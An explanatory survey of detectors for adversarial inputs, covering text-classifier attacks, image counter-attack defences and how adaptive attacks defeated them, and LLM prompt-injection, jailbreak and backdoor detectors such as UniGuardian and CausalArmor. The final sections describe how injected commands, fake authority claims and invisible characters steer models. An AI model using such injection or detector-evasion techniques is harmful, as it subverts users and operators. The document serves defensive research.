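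TextDefense looks at the whole distribution of importance. Its title refers to entropy, a standard measure of spread. If qᵢ is word i's share of the total importance, the entropy is

H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ.

If four words have equal shares of the importance, the entropy is 1.39, while shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.59. An adversarial text could have either high or low entropy. A few decisive edits should concentrate importance and lower the entropy, but near the decision boundary many different words can change the label, which should raise it. Shen and colleagues propose TextDefense to address the limits of earlier defences, which cover only one kind of attack, require too much computation or fail against an adaptive attacker.

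### Masking the top words and measuring the shift

GPS records neither the label nor the score after a word disappears. It uses the text's embedding, which is the average of the vectors that the model's final layer produces for the pieces of the text. The method has four steps:

1. Rank the words by importance. The most successful ranking uses the gradient of the loss, the negative logarithm of the predicted class's probability. A word's importance is the length of this gradient, summed over the pieces that make up the word.
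2. Mask the K most important words, one at a time. Most of the experiments use K = 20.
3. Measure how far each mask turns the embedding. If e is the embedding of the full text and eₖ the embedding with word k masked, the word's sensitivity is sₖ = 1 − (e · eₖ)/(‖e‖ ‖eₖ‖). This is the cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles.
4. Write down the sensitivity and importance of every word in the original order, with zeros for the words outside the top K. A small network that reads the sequence in both directions then classifies the text as ordinary or adversarial.

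Unlike WDR's sorted list of margins, this sequence keeps the position of every swing.

Tuck and Verma tested GPS on IMDb, AG's News and Yelp reviews, with RoBERTa and DeBERTa as target models. Across the experiments, sensitivity averaged 0.028 in adversarial texts and 0.014 in ordinary ones. These distances correspond to angles of about 13.6 and 9.6 degrees. The adversarial texts were more sensitive in 88.9% of the experiments.

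The table shows detection accuracy on balanced test sets, averaged over the three datasets and two target models. The other GPS rankings use attention (the weights the model uses to combine information from different words), either alone or multiplied by gradients. The sharpness detector measures how much small changes to an input can raise the model's loss.

| Detector | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | All 18 settings |
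|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, gradient ranking | 83.2% | 89.4% | 92.9% | 88.5% |
| GPS, gradients and attention | 79.6% | 85.1% | 89.3% | 84.6% |
| GPS, attention | 72.5% | 79.3% | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| GPS, random words | 71.0% | 78.3% | 83.4% | 77.5% |
| TextShield | 81.0% | 86.1% | 85.4% | 84.2% |
| Sharpness | 85.1% | 87.0% | 84.9% | 85.7% |

GPS with gradient ranking is the most accurate detector on average, but its advantage depends on the attack. Tuck and Verma claim an accuracy of over 85% in their abstract, but GPS fell short of that in five of the eighteen settings, all with BERT-Attack. In every BERT-Attack setting, at least one other detector was more accurate, if only slightly. GPS's highest and lowest accuracies were both with DeBERTa on IMDb, 96.8% against DeepWordBug and 75.5% against BERT-Attack.

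TextShield does worse in Tuck and Verma's tests than in its own paper. Against TextFooler on IMDb, its accuracy was 87.0% with RoBERTa and 75.6% with DeBERTa, while Shen and colleagues reported an F1 of 96.6% with BERT. The target models differ, and Tuck and Verma had to rebuild TextShield because they found no official code. The original also cuts each text to 128 word pieces. If the rebuilt version does the same, it leaves out at least 40% of an average IMDb review.

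GPS usually transfers well to attacks and datasets it wasn't trained on. A detector trained on TextFooler reached an F1 of 0.915 on DeepWordBug and 0.839 on BERT-Attack. Training on Yelp and testing on IMDb gave 0.878, and the reverse gave 0.855. The exception is a detector trained on DeepWordBug, which reached 0.943 on that attack but only 0.649 on BERT-Attack, slightly less than flagging every input would get.

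Tuck and Verma attribute this failure to DeepWordBug being the weakest of the three attacks, which prepares the detector poorly for a stronger one. But the type of edit may matter more than its strength. A misspelling breaks a word into unusual pieces, whereas BERT-Attack inserts real words that suit the context. A detector that has learned to spot misspellings could easily miss these words. Anyone training GPS should therefore include word substitutions among the attack examples.

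Tuck and Verma (2025), in the extended version of their paper, also varied K from 5 to 50 against BERT-Attack on RoBERTa. With five words, GPS reached over 98% of its performance with fifty. For a news item of 43 words, K = 5 requires six runs of the classifier and a gradient computation, compared with more than forty runs for WDR, and the difference is much larger for a long review. GPS is fast only when K is small. In their timings, it took between 28 and 249 seconds depending on K and the dataset, compared with 51 to 86 for the sharpness detector and 111 to 233 for TextShield.

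### Whether the signal lies in the edited words

The extended version illustrates GPS with the sentence "The film was severely awful", in which an attack changes "awful" to "terrible". The sensitivity is 0.010 for "film", 0.012 for "severely" and 0.028 for "terrible", while "awful" had 0.014. In this picture, the signal is local: the planted word stands out and its neighbours look normal. (The last two values equal the averages over all the experiments, so the example is probably schematic.)

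In a control experiment, Tuck and Verma masked 20 random words instead of the 20 most important ones. Mean sensitivity was 0.026 in adversarial texts and 0.013 in ordinary ones. The ratio of adversarial to ordinary sensitivity, averaged over the experiments, was 1.88, compared with 1.93 for gradient ranking. Tuck and Verma conclude that instability is a general property of adversarial texts and does not depend on how the detector picks words.

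A rough calculation supports them for long texts. Suppose an attack changes 13 words in a 215-word review, and only those words have raised sensitivity. Random masks hit an edited word about 6% of the time, so the edited words would need a sensitivity of about 0.23 to lift the average from 0.013 to 0.026. If gradient ranking put ten of them in its top 20, the average over those 20 words would be about 0.12, more than four times the observed 0.028. Much of the extra sensitivity must therefore lie in words that the attacker did not change. The argument is weaker for short news items, where 20 random words are nearly half the text and often include an edit.

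Yet gradient ranking clearly detects better. On IMDb reviews attacked with BERT-Attack, with DeBERTa as the target, it was 75.5% accurate, compared with 60.6% for random masking. The ratios can still be nearly equal because a ratio of averages doesn't show how much the two groups overlap. Suppose the average sensitivity of a text follows a bell curve centered on 0.014 for ordinary texts and 0.028 for adversarial ones. A threshold halfway between the two averages classifies 84% of the texts correctly if both curves have a standard deviation of 0.007, but only 60% if it is 0.028, although the ratio is 2 in both cases. Random masking probably increases the spread, since one sample may contain several edited words and another mostly words such as "the". The nearly equal ratios are also averages over 18 settings, so the ratios for this one could be quite different.

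The detector's input is the full sequence of values, not just their average, so one planted word with a high value can stand out even if it barely changes the mean. A text can have both a general rise in sensitivity and a local peak, and gradient ranking is better at finding the peak. On Yelp reviews with one to six edits, the 20 words it ranked highest included over 80% of the edited words.

But gradient and random ranking differ in more than which words they select. With gradient ranking, the network receives the size of each selected word's gradient as well as the word's sensitivity. In the random control, Tuck and Verma set the importance of every selected word to 1, which removes the information about gradient size. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is proportional to 1 − p. For a word that moves the margin by one unit, the gradient is 0.5 at the boundary and 0.018 at a margin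 of 4. The detector could therefore use the size of the gradients alone to estimate how close the whole text is to the boundary. Some of the 15-point difference may come from this, rather than from finding the edited words.

One of Tuck and Verma's side experiments supports the same conclusion. They ranked words by integrated gradients on AG's News items attacked with TextFooler. When they increased the number of steps used to approximate the integral from 10 to 100, the detection AUROC rose from 0.878 to 0.915, but the quality of the ranking, on a scale that rewards placing edited words near the top, rose only from 0.640 to 0.645. The importance values themselves therefore probably helped detection.

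They also tested, across all settings, whether rankings that are better at finding the edited words lead to better detection. The rank correlation between finding edited words and detection was 0.90 on AG's News and 0.72 on Yelp, but 0.26 on IMDb (not statistically significant) and −0.10 for DeepWordBug. The high correlations are consistent with a local signal but don't prove one, because gradient ranking could do better on both measures for different reasons. The IMDb results are harder to explain with a purely local signal, because masking 20 random words, less than a tenth of an average review, gave about 93% accuracy against DeepWordBug with either target model.

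The masking test by Wang and colleagues leaves the same ambiguity. If a text contains two edits, blanking 40% of the words at random removes at least one edit 64% of the time and both 16% of the time. Half of the adversarial items returned to the correct label, which could mean that the masks often hit an edit or that texts near the boundary change label under almost any disturbance.

A better test would mask only the words that the attacker left unchanged and compare their sensitivity with that of the same words in the original text. For GPS, it would also help to give the random control the real gradients of its chosen words. Until someone runs such tests, most plausibly both signals exist, with the general one dominating on long reviews and the local one adding more on short news items. An alarm can use either signal, but showing a moderator which word to distrust, or replacing that word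 as TextShield does, requires the local one.

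## Attacking the input a second time

If much of the signal comes from an input's nearness to the decision boundary, a defender can measure that nearness directly by attacking the input and seeing how easily its label changes. In this counter-attack, the defender runs a complete attack until the label changes, whereas the word-removal test uses only the first stage of an attack, the ranking of words. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, 2020) credits the idea to Worzyk and Kramer (2018). Most of the evidence comes from images, where an attack can move in very small steps and the distance it covers is easy to measure.

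The common image attacks differ in where they stop:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same amount, in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and stops after that one step.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) and its close relative, projected gradient descent (PGD), take many small steps of this kind, usually with a limit on the change to any pixel. Unless the attacker ends the search at the first wrong label, it can push the image deep into the wrong class.
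- JSMA changes a few influential pixels at a time until the label changes.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so in its basic form it stops just across the boundary.

### Counting the steps

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, flag images that are unusually easy to attack. They argue that training moves the model's decision boundary away from ordinary images, while most attackers stop soon after crossing it because they want a change too small to see. They first checked this with the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change that would alter an image's label. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the score averaged 0.385 for ordinary images and 0.0005 for images attacked with CW. But computing it took about 19 minutes per image, so they needed a faster measure.

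Their detector runs an iterative attack on the incoming image, stops when the label changes and records the number of steps. (They count steps because running time depends on the computer.) FGSM can't serve as the counter-attack, since it always takes one step. Zhao and colleagues turn the count into a verdict in two ways. One compares it with the counts of 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial images, finds the 100 closest and flags the image if most of those are adversarial. The other needs only ordinary images. If their counts have mean μ and standard deviation σ, it computes

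z = (number of steps − μ) / σ

and flags the image if z is below −1.28, which should catch 10% of ordinary images if the counts follow a bell curve. With an invented mean of 60 steps and a standard deviation of 20, the detector would flag every image that changed label in 34 steps or fewer. This version has a practical advantage over WDR and GPS, because the defender doesn't have to guess which attacks to train on.

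The table shows results for the second version with BIM as the counter-attack. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The middle columns give the average number of times the detector queried the classifier.

| Dataset | Queries, adversarial | Queries, ordinary | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 148 | 122 | 99.8% | up to 10.3% |
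| CIFAR10 | 14 | 65 | 35 | 93.0% | up to 26.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 4 | 2 | 95.2% | 10.4% |

The false-alarm rate on CIFAR10 is high because Zhao and colleagues chose the threshold to match another detector's accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNet, the verdict depends on a difference of only about one step. JSMA takes finer steps there, needing 6 queries for adversarial images and 67 for ordinary ones, but it detects about as well. Ordinary images take most of the computation, and a defender can reduce it by stopping the counter-attack at the threshold, since more steps would not change the verdict.

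Zhao and colleagues also combined four counter-attacks, including one that uses only the classifier's labels. They compared the number of steps each attack took on an image with the counts for known examples. This gave an average detection accuracy of 99.4% on MNIST, 92.3% on CIFAR10 and 94.5% on ImageNet.

How well the counter-attack detects adversarial images depends heavily on where the first attack stopped. The next table compares the average CLEVER score of attacked CIFAR10 images with the AUROC of the BIM counter-attack. Zhao and colleagues measured the AUROC in a separate experiment with the same models and attack tools.

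| First attack | CLEVER score (ordinary images: 0.385) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CW | 0.0005 | 0.998 |
| JSMA | 0.013 | 0.955 |
| BIM | 0.033 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.274 | 0.712 |

The detector does worse the farther the attack carries an image past the boundary. Zhao and colleagues blame the classifier for the weak FGSM result, since it was only 80.3% accurate and therefore easy to attack even on ordinary images. A better classifier did raise the AUROC for FGSM to 0.899. But FGSM also stops wherever its single step lands, and its images were almost as far from the boundary as ordinary ones. On MNIST, where ordinary images score about 3.56 and even FGSM images score only 0.11, the AUROC never falls below 0.99.

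### Measuring the distance moved

Rottmann and colleagues use CW for the counter-attack and flag the image if the counter-attack moves it only a small distance. Their main contribution is a proof that this works against CW itself under certain conditions.

The attack starts from an image x₀ of class t and minimises

F(x) = ‖x − x₀‖² + a · f(x),

where f(x) is the margin of class t while that class leads and zero once another class has overtaken it. The constant a sets the weight of this penalty. Inside the wrong class the penalty is zero, so only the distance term remains, and it pulls the image back towards x₀. Inside the original class, a large enough penalty pushes the image out again. A successful search therefore settles on the boundary.

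Rottmann and colleagues prove that if the first attack ends within a small distance ε of the point it converges to, a counter-attack with small enough steps stays within 3ε of that point, and so moves the image by at most 4ε. As the first attack runs longer, ε shrinks towards zero, while ordinary images stay at some positive distance from the boundary. The AUROC therefore tends to 1. The proof covers Euclidean distance and networks built from linear pieces, and it assumes that the attacker doesn't require a margin beyond the boundary. Under those assumptions, an attacker who minimises the change to the image more thoroughly makes it easier to detect.

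On CIFAR10 and ImageNet, Rottmann and colleagues could not check the assumptions, but the method still worked well. With Euclidean distance in both attacks, the AUROC was 0.991 on CIFAR10 and 0.960 on ImageNet. They also tried every pairing of three distance measures for the two attacks: the number of pixels changed, Euclidean distance and the largest change to any pixel. The AUROC ranged from 0.892 to 0.997, so detection suffers little if the defender guesses the attacker's distance measure wrongly.

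At the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on CIFAR10, the detector caught 96.1% of the adversarial images and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the ordinary ones. (For a slightly different threshold, the paper reports 16 false alarms in its text and 208 in its table. The table's figure is consistent with the reported accuracy.) With the largest pixel change as the distance measure, the detector caught 98.2% of the adversarial images but wrongly flagged 16% of the ordinary ones.

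The counter-attack can also suggest the correct label, but less reliably than it detects attacks. On CIFAR10, it returned 99.94% of the attacked images to their original class, but only 73.3% when the first attack aimed at a particular wrong class, probably because the nearest boundary was often with a third class.

*Detection by Attack* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls its version an undercover attack. According to the paper's code page, the defender first adds adversarial images to the classifier's training data, then trains a small neural network to do the detection. Rottmann and colleagues say the undercover attack measures the change in the softmax probabilities, while their own method uses the change in the pixels. An invented two-class example shows why measuring probabilities can work. In it, the counter-attack stops when the old class's probability reaches 49%. An ordinary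 image that started at 99% has then lost 50 percentage points, while an adversarial image that started at 52% has lost only three.

Probabilities hardly change far from the boundary, however, so this measure is a poor guide to how far beyond it a confident image lies. Rottmann and colleagues quote an accuracy of 97.9% for the undercover attack against CW on CIFAR10, and 96.1% for their own detector. The comparison is only rough because Zhou and colleagues also retrain the classifier, which a defender using someone else's model cannot do.

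### Random noise in place of an attack

A defender can also disturb the image at random and look for a swing in the logits. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measure how much of the predicted class's lead disappears under noise. If y is the predicted class and z another class, the lead is L(x) = f_y(x) − f_z(x), and the test averages

L(x) − L(x + η)

over many samples of random noise η. Since some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, Roth and colleagues standardise the result by the mean and standard deviation for ordinary images with the same pair. They flag the image if the result exceeds the threshold for any class z. The class that exceeds its threshold by the most becomes the corrected label.

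When noise is added to an ordinary image, the predicted class should keep most of its lead, because training makes classifiers fairly stable under noise. An attacker's edit is fitted very precisely to one image, so noise should partly undo it and move the logits back towards the true class. Against PGD on CIFAR10, the test caught 99% of the adversarial images with a false-alarm rate below 1%, and correction raised accuracy on these images to 92%. On ImageNet, the test caught 99% with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

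This test catches PGD images even though PGD can push them far from the boundary. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains that the loss of lead can be large either because little lead remains under noise or because the lead was abnormally large to begin with. In an invented example, noise reduces an ordinary image's lead from 8 to 7, a loss of 1. A CW image just past the boundary goes from 0.2 to −3, a loss of 3.2. A PGD image goes from 30 to 15, a loss of 15, although it is still confidently misclassified. The test catches both kinds of adversarial image but would miss one whose lead fell from 8 to 7.

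Roth and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the test and concluded that the attacker could not evade it. Their attack combined PGD with averaging over the noise, so that the wrong label would survive the noise. Tramèr and colleagues point out that averaging makes the image more stable but does not stop PGD from building up an abnormally large lead for that label.

Tramèr and colleagues instead made the adversarial image's logits resemble those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector flagged only 17% of the images. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise flagged 10%, perhaps because it needed more lenient thresholds to keep false alarms down. When they also made the logits match under noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, lower than the detector's false-alarm rate, and every image still fooled the classifier. The original paper had claimed a 71.4% detection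 rate for this setting, presumably against its own informed attacker. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), which appeared several months before Tramèr and colleagues' paper, describes a very similar attack, which they credit as independent work.

### Too few steps or too many

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019; listed as Hu, Yu and colleagues in the conference version) also counts the steps of a counter-attack, but it flags an image when the count is unusually high. This looks like the reverse of Attack as Defense.

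Their argument starts from two properties of ordinary images. Random noise rarely changes the label, but an attack that follows the gradient can change it in a few steps. The regions where the classifier errs are close to almost every image, yet so thin that random noise seldom lands in them. Yu and colleagues check for both properties with three measurements:

- the total change in the class probabilities when they add random noise;
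- the number of gradient steps needed to reach a randomly chosen class;
- the number of gradient steps needed to reach any other class.

They flag the image if any of the three exceeds its threshold.

The noise test handles attackers who don't know about the defence. Yu and colleagues found that these attackers' images are close to the boundary and that the number of steps to a random class can't distinguish them from ordinary images. With a tight limit on pixel changes, the full detector caught 97.6% of PGD images and 98.1% of CW images on ImageNet, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

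The step count is meant to catch attacks that already pass the noise test. Yu and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with a method that also made the wrong label withstand noise. After about 100 iterations, the attacked images' responses to noise overlapped with those of ordinary images. At almost the same point, the number of steps needed to reach a random class began to rise above the ordinary range, because the attack had made the images withstand noise by moving them deep into the wrong class.

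Whether adversarial images need unusually few or unusually many counter-attack steps depends on where the first attack stops. In the invented example below, each step of the counter-attack lowers the margin by 0.5, and the label changes when the margin reaches zero. One detector flags images that need fewer than 4 steps to change label, and the other flags those that need more than 16.

| Image | Margin | Steps | "Too few" detector | "Too many" detector |
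|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 4 | 8 | passes | passes |
| attacked, stopped just past the boundary | 0.2 | 1 | flagged | passes |
| attacked, pushed deep into the wrong class | 12 | 24 | passes | flagged |
| attacked, stopped at an ordinary margin | 4 | 8 | passes | passes |

The same attack can fall in different rows depending on how it is run. Rottmann and colleagues run CW with no extra margin, so it stops at the boundary. Yu and colleagues use a variant that aims for a chosen margin, and they report that it moves images "much farther into the decision boundary".

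The class that the counter-attack aims for also matters. An adversarial image that has just crossed the boundary is very close to its original class, but not necessarily to any other. In Zhao and colleagues' CLEVER scores for CW on CIFAR10, an ordinary image was about 770 times as far from the nearest boundary as an adversarial one, but less than 5 times as far from the least likely class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random target is almost never the original class, which helps explain why this count could not detect images near the boundary.

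Yu and colleagues' count of steps to any other class behaves differently. In their ImageNet tests with an informed attacker, it caught 0.1% to 15.4% of the adversarial images at a false-alarm rate of 20%. Because these detection rates are below the false-alarm rate, they suggest that the adversarial images tended to need fewer steps than ordinary ones. Attack as Defense relies on that pattern. It arose here partly because the attacker was trying to keep the count low.

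Step size probably contributed too. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code moved the image in proportion to the raw gradient, whereas the usual PGD takes steps of fixed size. The gradient for leaving the predicted class shrinks as confidence rises, as it did in GPS, so a confident ordinary image may need many steps even if the boundary is close. The gradient towards an unlikely class doesn't shrink in this way. This fits Yu and colleagues' settings, which use steps 40 times as large for the any-class count and allow 1,000 of them instead of 200. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better with the usual fixed steps.

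### Passing both tests

A defender could flag images that need too few or too many steps, but an attacker could evade this check by stopping at an ordinary margin. Yu and colleagues added the noise test to try to prevent this, arguing that an adversarial image can't easily withstand noise while staying close to the boundary.

They tested this more thoroughly than many earlier papers did. Their attacker knew the whole defence and pursued four goals at once: a wrong label, stability under noise, a short path to other classes and a short path out of the predicted one. They varied the attack's loss function and learning rate, and tried a second network and an attack that needs no gradients. In the main ImageNet tests, the detector caught at least 49% of the adversarial images at a false-alarm rate of 20%, and at least 26% at 10%. An older detector caught almost none. The attacks could visibly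 distort the images, which made the test harder for the defence.

The results for the individual checks seemed to confirm the conflict, with the attacker escaping one check only by failing the other. When PGD used the lowest learning rate, the noise test flagged 58.5% of the images and the random-class step count flagged 20.5%. At the highest rate, the noise test flagged 6.6% and the step count 72.4%. Yu and colleagues still did not claim that their method was immune to an informed attacker.

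Tramèr and colleagues completely broke Yu and colleagues' detection method. The table gives the method's lowest detection rate in Yu and colleagues' main tests, at a false-alarm rate of 20%, and the result of the new attack.

| Dataset | Original detection rate | Detection rate after the new attack | Classifier's accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 37.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 49.0% | 0% | below 1% |

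An image can pass both checks at once, because ordinary images do. Tramèr and colleagues began with an adversarial image that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence and moved it gradually back towards the original. The image was too many steps from the boundary at first, and too sensitive to noise just before it crossed back. They often found a point in between that passed both checks and still had the wrong label. The conflict that Yu and colleagues observed therefore came largely from their search, which had to balance four goals at once. Tramèr and colleagues had suspected from the start that the first goal would drown out the others.

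This result also weakens one of the arguments for Attack as Defense. Zhao and colleagues considered an attacker who adds the number of counter-attack steps to the attack's objective. They did not test this attack, which they called infeasible because the count has no useful gradient and running a counter-attack at every iteration would be too slow. But Tramèr and colleagues controlled a similar count without its gradient, by checking images at different distances from the original.

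Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who uses CW to aim for a larger margin, κ. On MNIST, raising κ from 0 to 8 increased the average number of steps from 1 to 43. Their detector still caught every adversarial image up to κ = 15 and about 97% at κ = 20. They then added a second detector, an autoencoder, which is a network trained to reproduce ordinary images, and flagged any image it reproduced badly. The autoencoder missed 21% of the attacks at κ = 0 but none at κ = 20, where the changes to the image were about twice as large. No attack passed both detectors. The combination is sensible, but the attack they describe only raised κ and did not also try to fool the autoencoder.

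Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR10 test used a classifier trained on adversarial images, so successful attacks needed larger changes. Without the detector, the attack succeeded 72% of the time at κ = 0. It never succeeded at κ = 15 or above, because the test limited the total change to the image. With the detector, it succeeded at most 3% of the time. The two defences complement each other here because the detector catches the small changes and the training blocks many of the larger ones.

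They did not report how well the detector works alone on an ordinarily trained CIFAR10 classifier, and judging by their other figures, it could fail. On such a classifier, raising κ from 0 to 6 increased the average number of steps from 1.4 to 24.5. At that rate, the count would reach the CIFAR10 threshold of 35 at a κ of about 9. The total change to the image would then be about 1.05, well within the limit of 1.6 that Zhao and colleagues allowed in their test. This is a rough estimate, because the threshold and the step counts come from different networks.

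## Looking for swings in prompts and injected text

A language model works from a prompt, which may combine a user's request with emails, web pages or other outside text. Attackers usually add text to the prompt instead of replacing words in it. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in outside text so that the model follows it instead of the user. In a suffix attack, a user appends a string of tokens (words and word pieces) to a harmful request so that the model complies. Other attacks insert characters that the model reads but people can't see. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) points out that a user trying to get past a model's safety training doesn't need to make the edit subtle, and that the added text can be longer than the request.

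When an attacker adds text to an input, the defender can restore the original exactly by removing the addition. But the defender doesn't know how long the addition is, and a ten-word instruction may still work with one word missing. Detectors for prompts therefore remove sentences, random sets of words or whole documents.

They also need a different score, because a model that writes free text has no short list of classes to measure a margin between. If the model chooses from a list of options, the defender can use each option's probability. Otherwise, the defender can use the probability of the model's own answer or of each token in the prompt.

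### Removing sentences and option names

In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) of Intel tested detectors on Laya, an open model that reads a text and a question and assigns a probability to each of several named options. Software might use such a model to sort customer emails and act on its choice without anyone reading them. Khan and P applied 81 programmed edits to 566 synthetic items. The figures below are for a version of Laya they trained further on 2,818 examples, 109 of which contained injected sentences. This version answered 87.1% of the unedited items correctly.

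On those items, newly worded commands to choose a particular wrong option succeeded 36.3% of the time, and false claims that a reviewer or customer had confirmed that option succeeded 37.5% of the time. The commands had to name the option to work well, since one that named no option moved the answer to the attacker's choice only 2.0% of the time. Inserting a zero-width space, an invisible character, after every character did more damage, turning 72% of the model's correct answers wrong.

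Given the role of the names, one simple test is to delete every option name from the text and measure how far the probabilities shift. Khan and P compared this test with three others: removing one sentence at a time and recording the largest shift, listing the options in reverse order, and using low confidence alone. The table gives the mean AUROC for distinguishing a successfully attacked item from the same item without the edit. Khan and P did not use the attacks in the last two columns when designing their defences.

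| Signal | Attacks available during design | New injections and decoys | New character edits and filler text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one sentence at a time | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Deleting every option name | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Reversing the order of the options | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Low confidence | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Sentence removal detects attacks poorly across the tests. One likely reason is that the model's score for many honest texts also depends on a single sentence, much as its score for short reviews depends on a few words, which causes false alarms in WDR. Another is that an attacker can repeat the message, so removing one injected sentence leaves the others in place. In a mixture of unedited items and new attacks, the model answered 67.7% correctly. Withholding the 20% of items that sentence removal marked as most suspicious raised accuracy on the rest to only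 67.9%, while withholding the 20% marked by name deletion raised it to 79.5%.

Name deletion works so well on injections because it removes the option name, which the attacker needs most, wherever it appears in the text. Its AUROC rounds to 1.00 on plain commands, imitation model replies and false claims of authority. It would probably do worse where honest writers also use the option names, as a customer with a billing problem might write "billing". It also has nothing to delete when the attacker leaves the name out, and text that gave only the description of the wrong option still succeeded 16.6% of the time.

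Deleting names doesn't repair a text whose characters have changed throughout, so the test does no better than chance on these edits. Low confidence is a more useful sign of them, because the damaged text seems to leave the model unsure. Character edits break words into unfamiliar tokens, and the more tokens an edit added, the more correct answers the model lost (a rank correlation of 0.96 across 16 edits). Injected commands have the opposite effect on confidence. When newly worded commands succeeded, the median probability of the chosen option was 0.97, so a service that sends only low-confidence answers to a person would let most of them through.

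Cleaning the text works better against character edits than detecting them. A program that removes invisible characters and converts look-alike letters reduced the losses caused by one group of these edits from 34.9% to 1.5%, without reducing accuracy on unedited items. Khan and P wrote the program knowing which edits they would test, so the result probably overstates the program's benefit.

They also set each alarm threshold to give 5% false alarms on familiar tasks, then tested it on a new list of options and on texts in other languages. Name deletion falsely flagged 8% of unedited items and caught 67% of the new attacks, while sentence removal falsely flagged 14% and caught 20%.

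This evidence comes from texts and labels that language models produced, attacks that Khan and P wrote by hand, and versions of one underlying network. Khan and P expect the ranking of the attacks to hold on real messages but can't say how the success rates would change. They did not test attacks designed to evade name deletion.

### Masking random words and comparing answers

For models that write free text, Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *UniGuardian*, keep the answer fixed and change the prompt. The model first writes its answer. The detector then makes n copies of the prompt, masks m random words in each, and measures how much the logits for that same answer change:

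Sᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ (σ(Lᵢⱼ) − σ(L_bⱼ))².

Here k is the number of tokens in the answer, Lᵢⱼ contains the logits at the j-th token with masked copy i, L_bⱼ contains the logits at the same token with the full prompt, and σ maps each logit to a value between 0 and 1. Fixing the answer lets the detector compare the same position in every copy, even if the model would have worded its answer differently without the masked words.

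The detector converts the n values into z-scores, using their own mean and standard deviation, and takes the highest as the prompt's suspicion score. Because it compares values only within one prompt, it discards the general instability that GPS and WDR can use. If every mask disturbs the answer equally, no copy stands out. It responds only to a local signal, which benign prompts can also produce.

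By default, n is twice the length of the prompt and m is the length raised to the power 0.3. A 118-word prompt is therefore copied 236 times with four words masked in each copy, so any given word has a 99.97% chance of being masked at least once.

On five sets of prompt injections and four language models, AUROC ranged from 0.749 to 0.895. Lin and colleagues say their detector consistently came first, but their table shows another method ahead in three of the twenty settings. Detection was much better for backdoors, where someone has trained the model to respond to a planted trigger. With a single trigger word or phrase, AUROC was between 0.936 and 0.999. In these cases, a few words should account for almost all of the change. The test sets exclude failed attacks.

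AUROC was also between 0.96 and 0.99 on jailbreaks, prompts that people had written to get past a model's safety training. Prompt length may explain part of this result. The highest of many z-scores tends to rise with the number of copies, even when nothing is wrong. If the values follow a bell curve, it averages about 2.8 for 236 copies and 3.5 for 2,470, the number for a prompt of 1,235 words. Longer jailbreaks would therefore get higher scores than shorter honest prompts. (Lin and colleagues mention scores above 4,000 for backdoors. The highest of n ordinary z-scores can't exceed √n, so their program presumably standardises in some other way.)

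The method fails when an attack can't be undone by removing a small part of it. When Lin and colleagues rephrased harmful requests with AdvPrompter, a language model trained to write attacks, the method's AUROC fell to 0.67. Asking a language model whether to allow the prompt scored 0.81, because the rephrased requests still mentioned their harmful subject.

Running all the masked copies takes a lot of computation. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the detector took 18.4 seconds per prompt on one set of injections. Processing the copies alongside the original while the model wrote its answer reduced this to 7.3 seconds, though the computer still had to process every copy.

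### Removing a whole document or the user's request

Agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or payment services, give the defender a convenient unit to remove. Each web page, email or tool result reaches the model as a separate piece of text. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use this to measure what is driving an agent's decision. When the agent proposes an action that could do harm, such as sending money, they calculate the influence of each piece of context X on the action Y:

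Δ_X = [ln P(Y | C) − ln P(Y | C∖X)] / |Y|,

where C is the full context, C∖X is the context without X, and |Y| is the number of tokens in the agent's output. They flag an outside source S if

Δ_S > Δ_U − τ,

where Δ_U is the influence of the user's request. With the default τ of zero, the test flags any source that has more influence than the request. A positive τ also flags sources with slightly less.

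In an invented example, an agent proposes a payment in 20 tokens, with a total log-probability of −10. Without the user's request, the total falls to −12, and without a certain email it falls to −50. The request therefore has an influence of 0.1 per token and the email 2.0. Because the email has more influence than the request, the test flags it. In a case with no attack, removing the request might lower the total to −60 and removing the email might lower it to −20. The request then has an influence of 2.5 and the email 0.5, so the payment goes ahead. The email matters in both cases, so an alarm based on its influence alone would be less useful. But if the user asks the agent to pay the bill in an email, only the email contains the amount and account number. The email could then have more influence than the request and cause a false alarm.

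Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so Kim and colleagues calculate them with a smaller open model. After an alarm, another language model removes instructions from the flagged source, and the agent decides again without its earlier written reasoning. They tested this defence on DoomArena, where an attacking language model writes injections to suit the conversation. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, attack success fell from 88.9% to 3.7%. The agent completed 71.0% of ordinary tasks, down from 73.6%, and took 38% longer. These results measure the whole defence, including the cleaning, so they don't give the influence test's own detection or false-alarm rate.

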